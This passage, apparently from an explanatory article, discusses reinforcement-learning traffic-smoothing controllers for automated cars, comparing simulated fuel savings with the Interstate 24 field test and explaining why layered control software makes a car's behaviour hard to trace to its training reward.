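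*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier simulation in which 4% of the cars were automated. It found fuel savings of more than 15% in traffic with many stop-and-go waves, and the controllers still worked when the researchers added lane changes. On Interstate 24, the test cars accounted for only about 1% of the recorded data, so the simulated saving isn't a good guide to the real one.

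### Driverless cars in service

The Interstate 24 cars also show why it is hard to trace a real car's behaviour to its reward. The learned policy output a target speed and gap, the team's software limited the target speed, and Nissan's cruise control determined how hard the car braked. If one of the cars had braked sharply in front of someone, any of the three could have been the cause.

Commercial systems can also be layered in this way. For example, the driving of PlusAI's trucks reflects safety checks as well as training. Alhuraish and colleagues describe automated cars' driving as conservative and rule-based, but do not explain how Waymo trained its cars. Their data can help explain how people behave around such cars, but not what effect a reward for progress would have on a public road.
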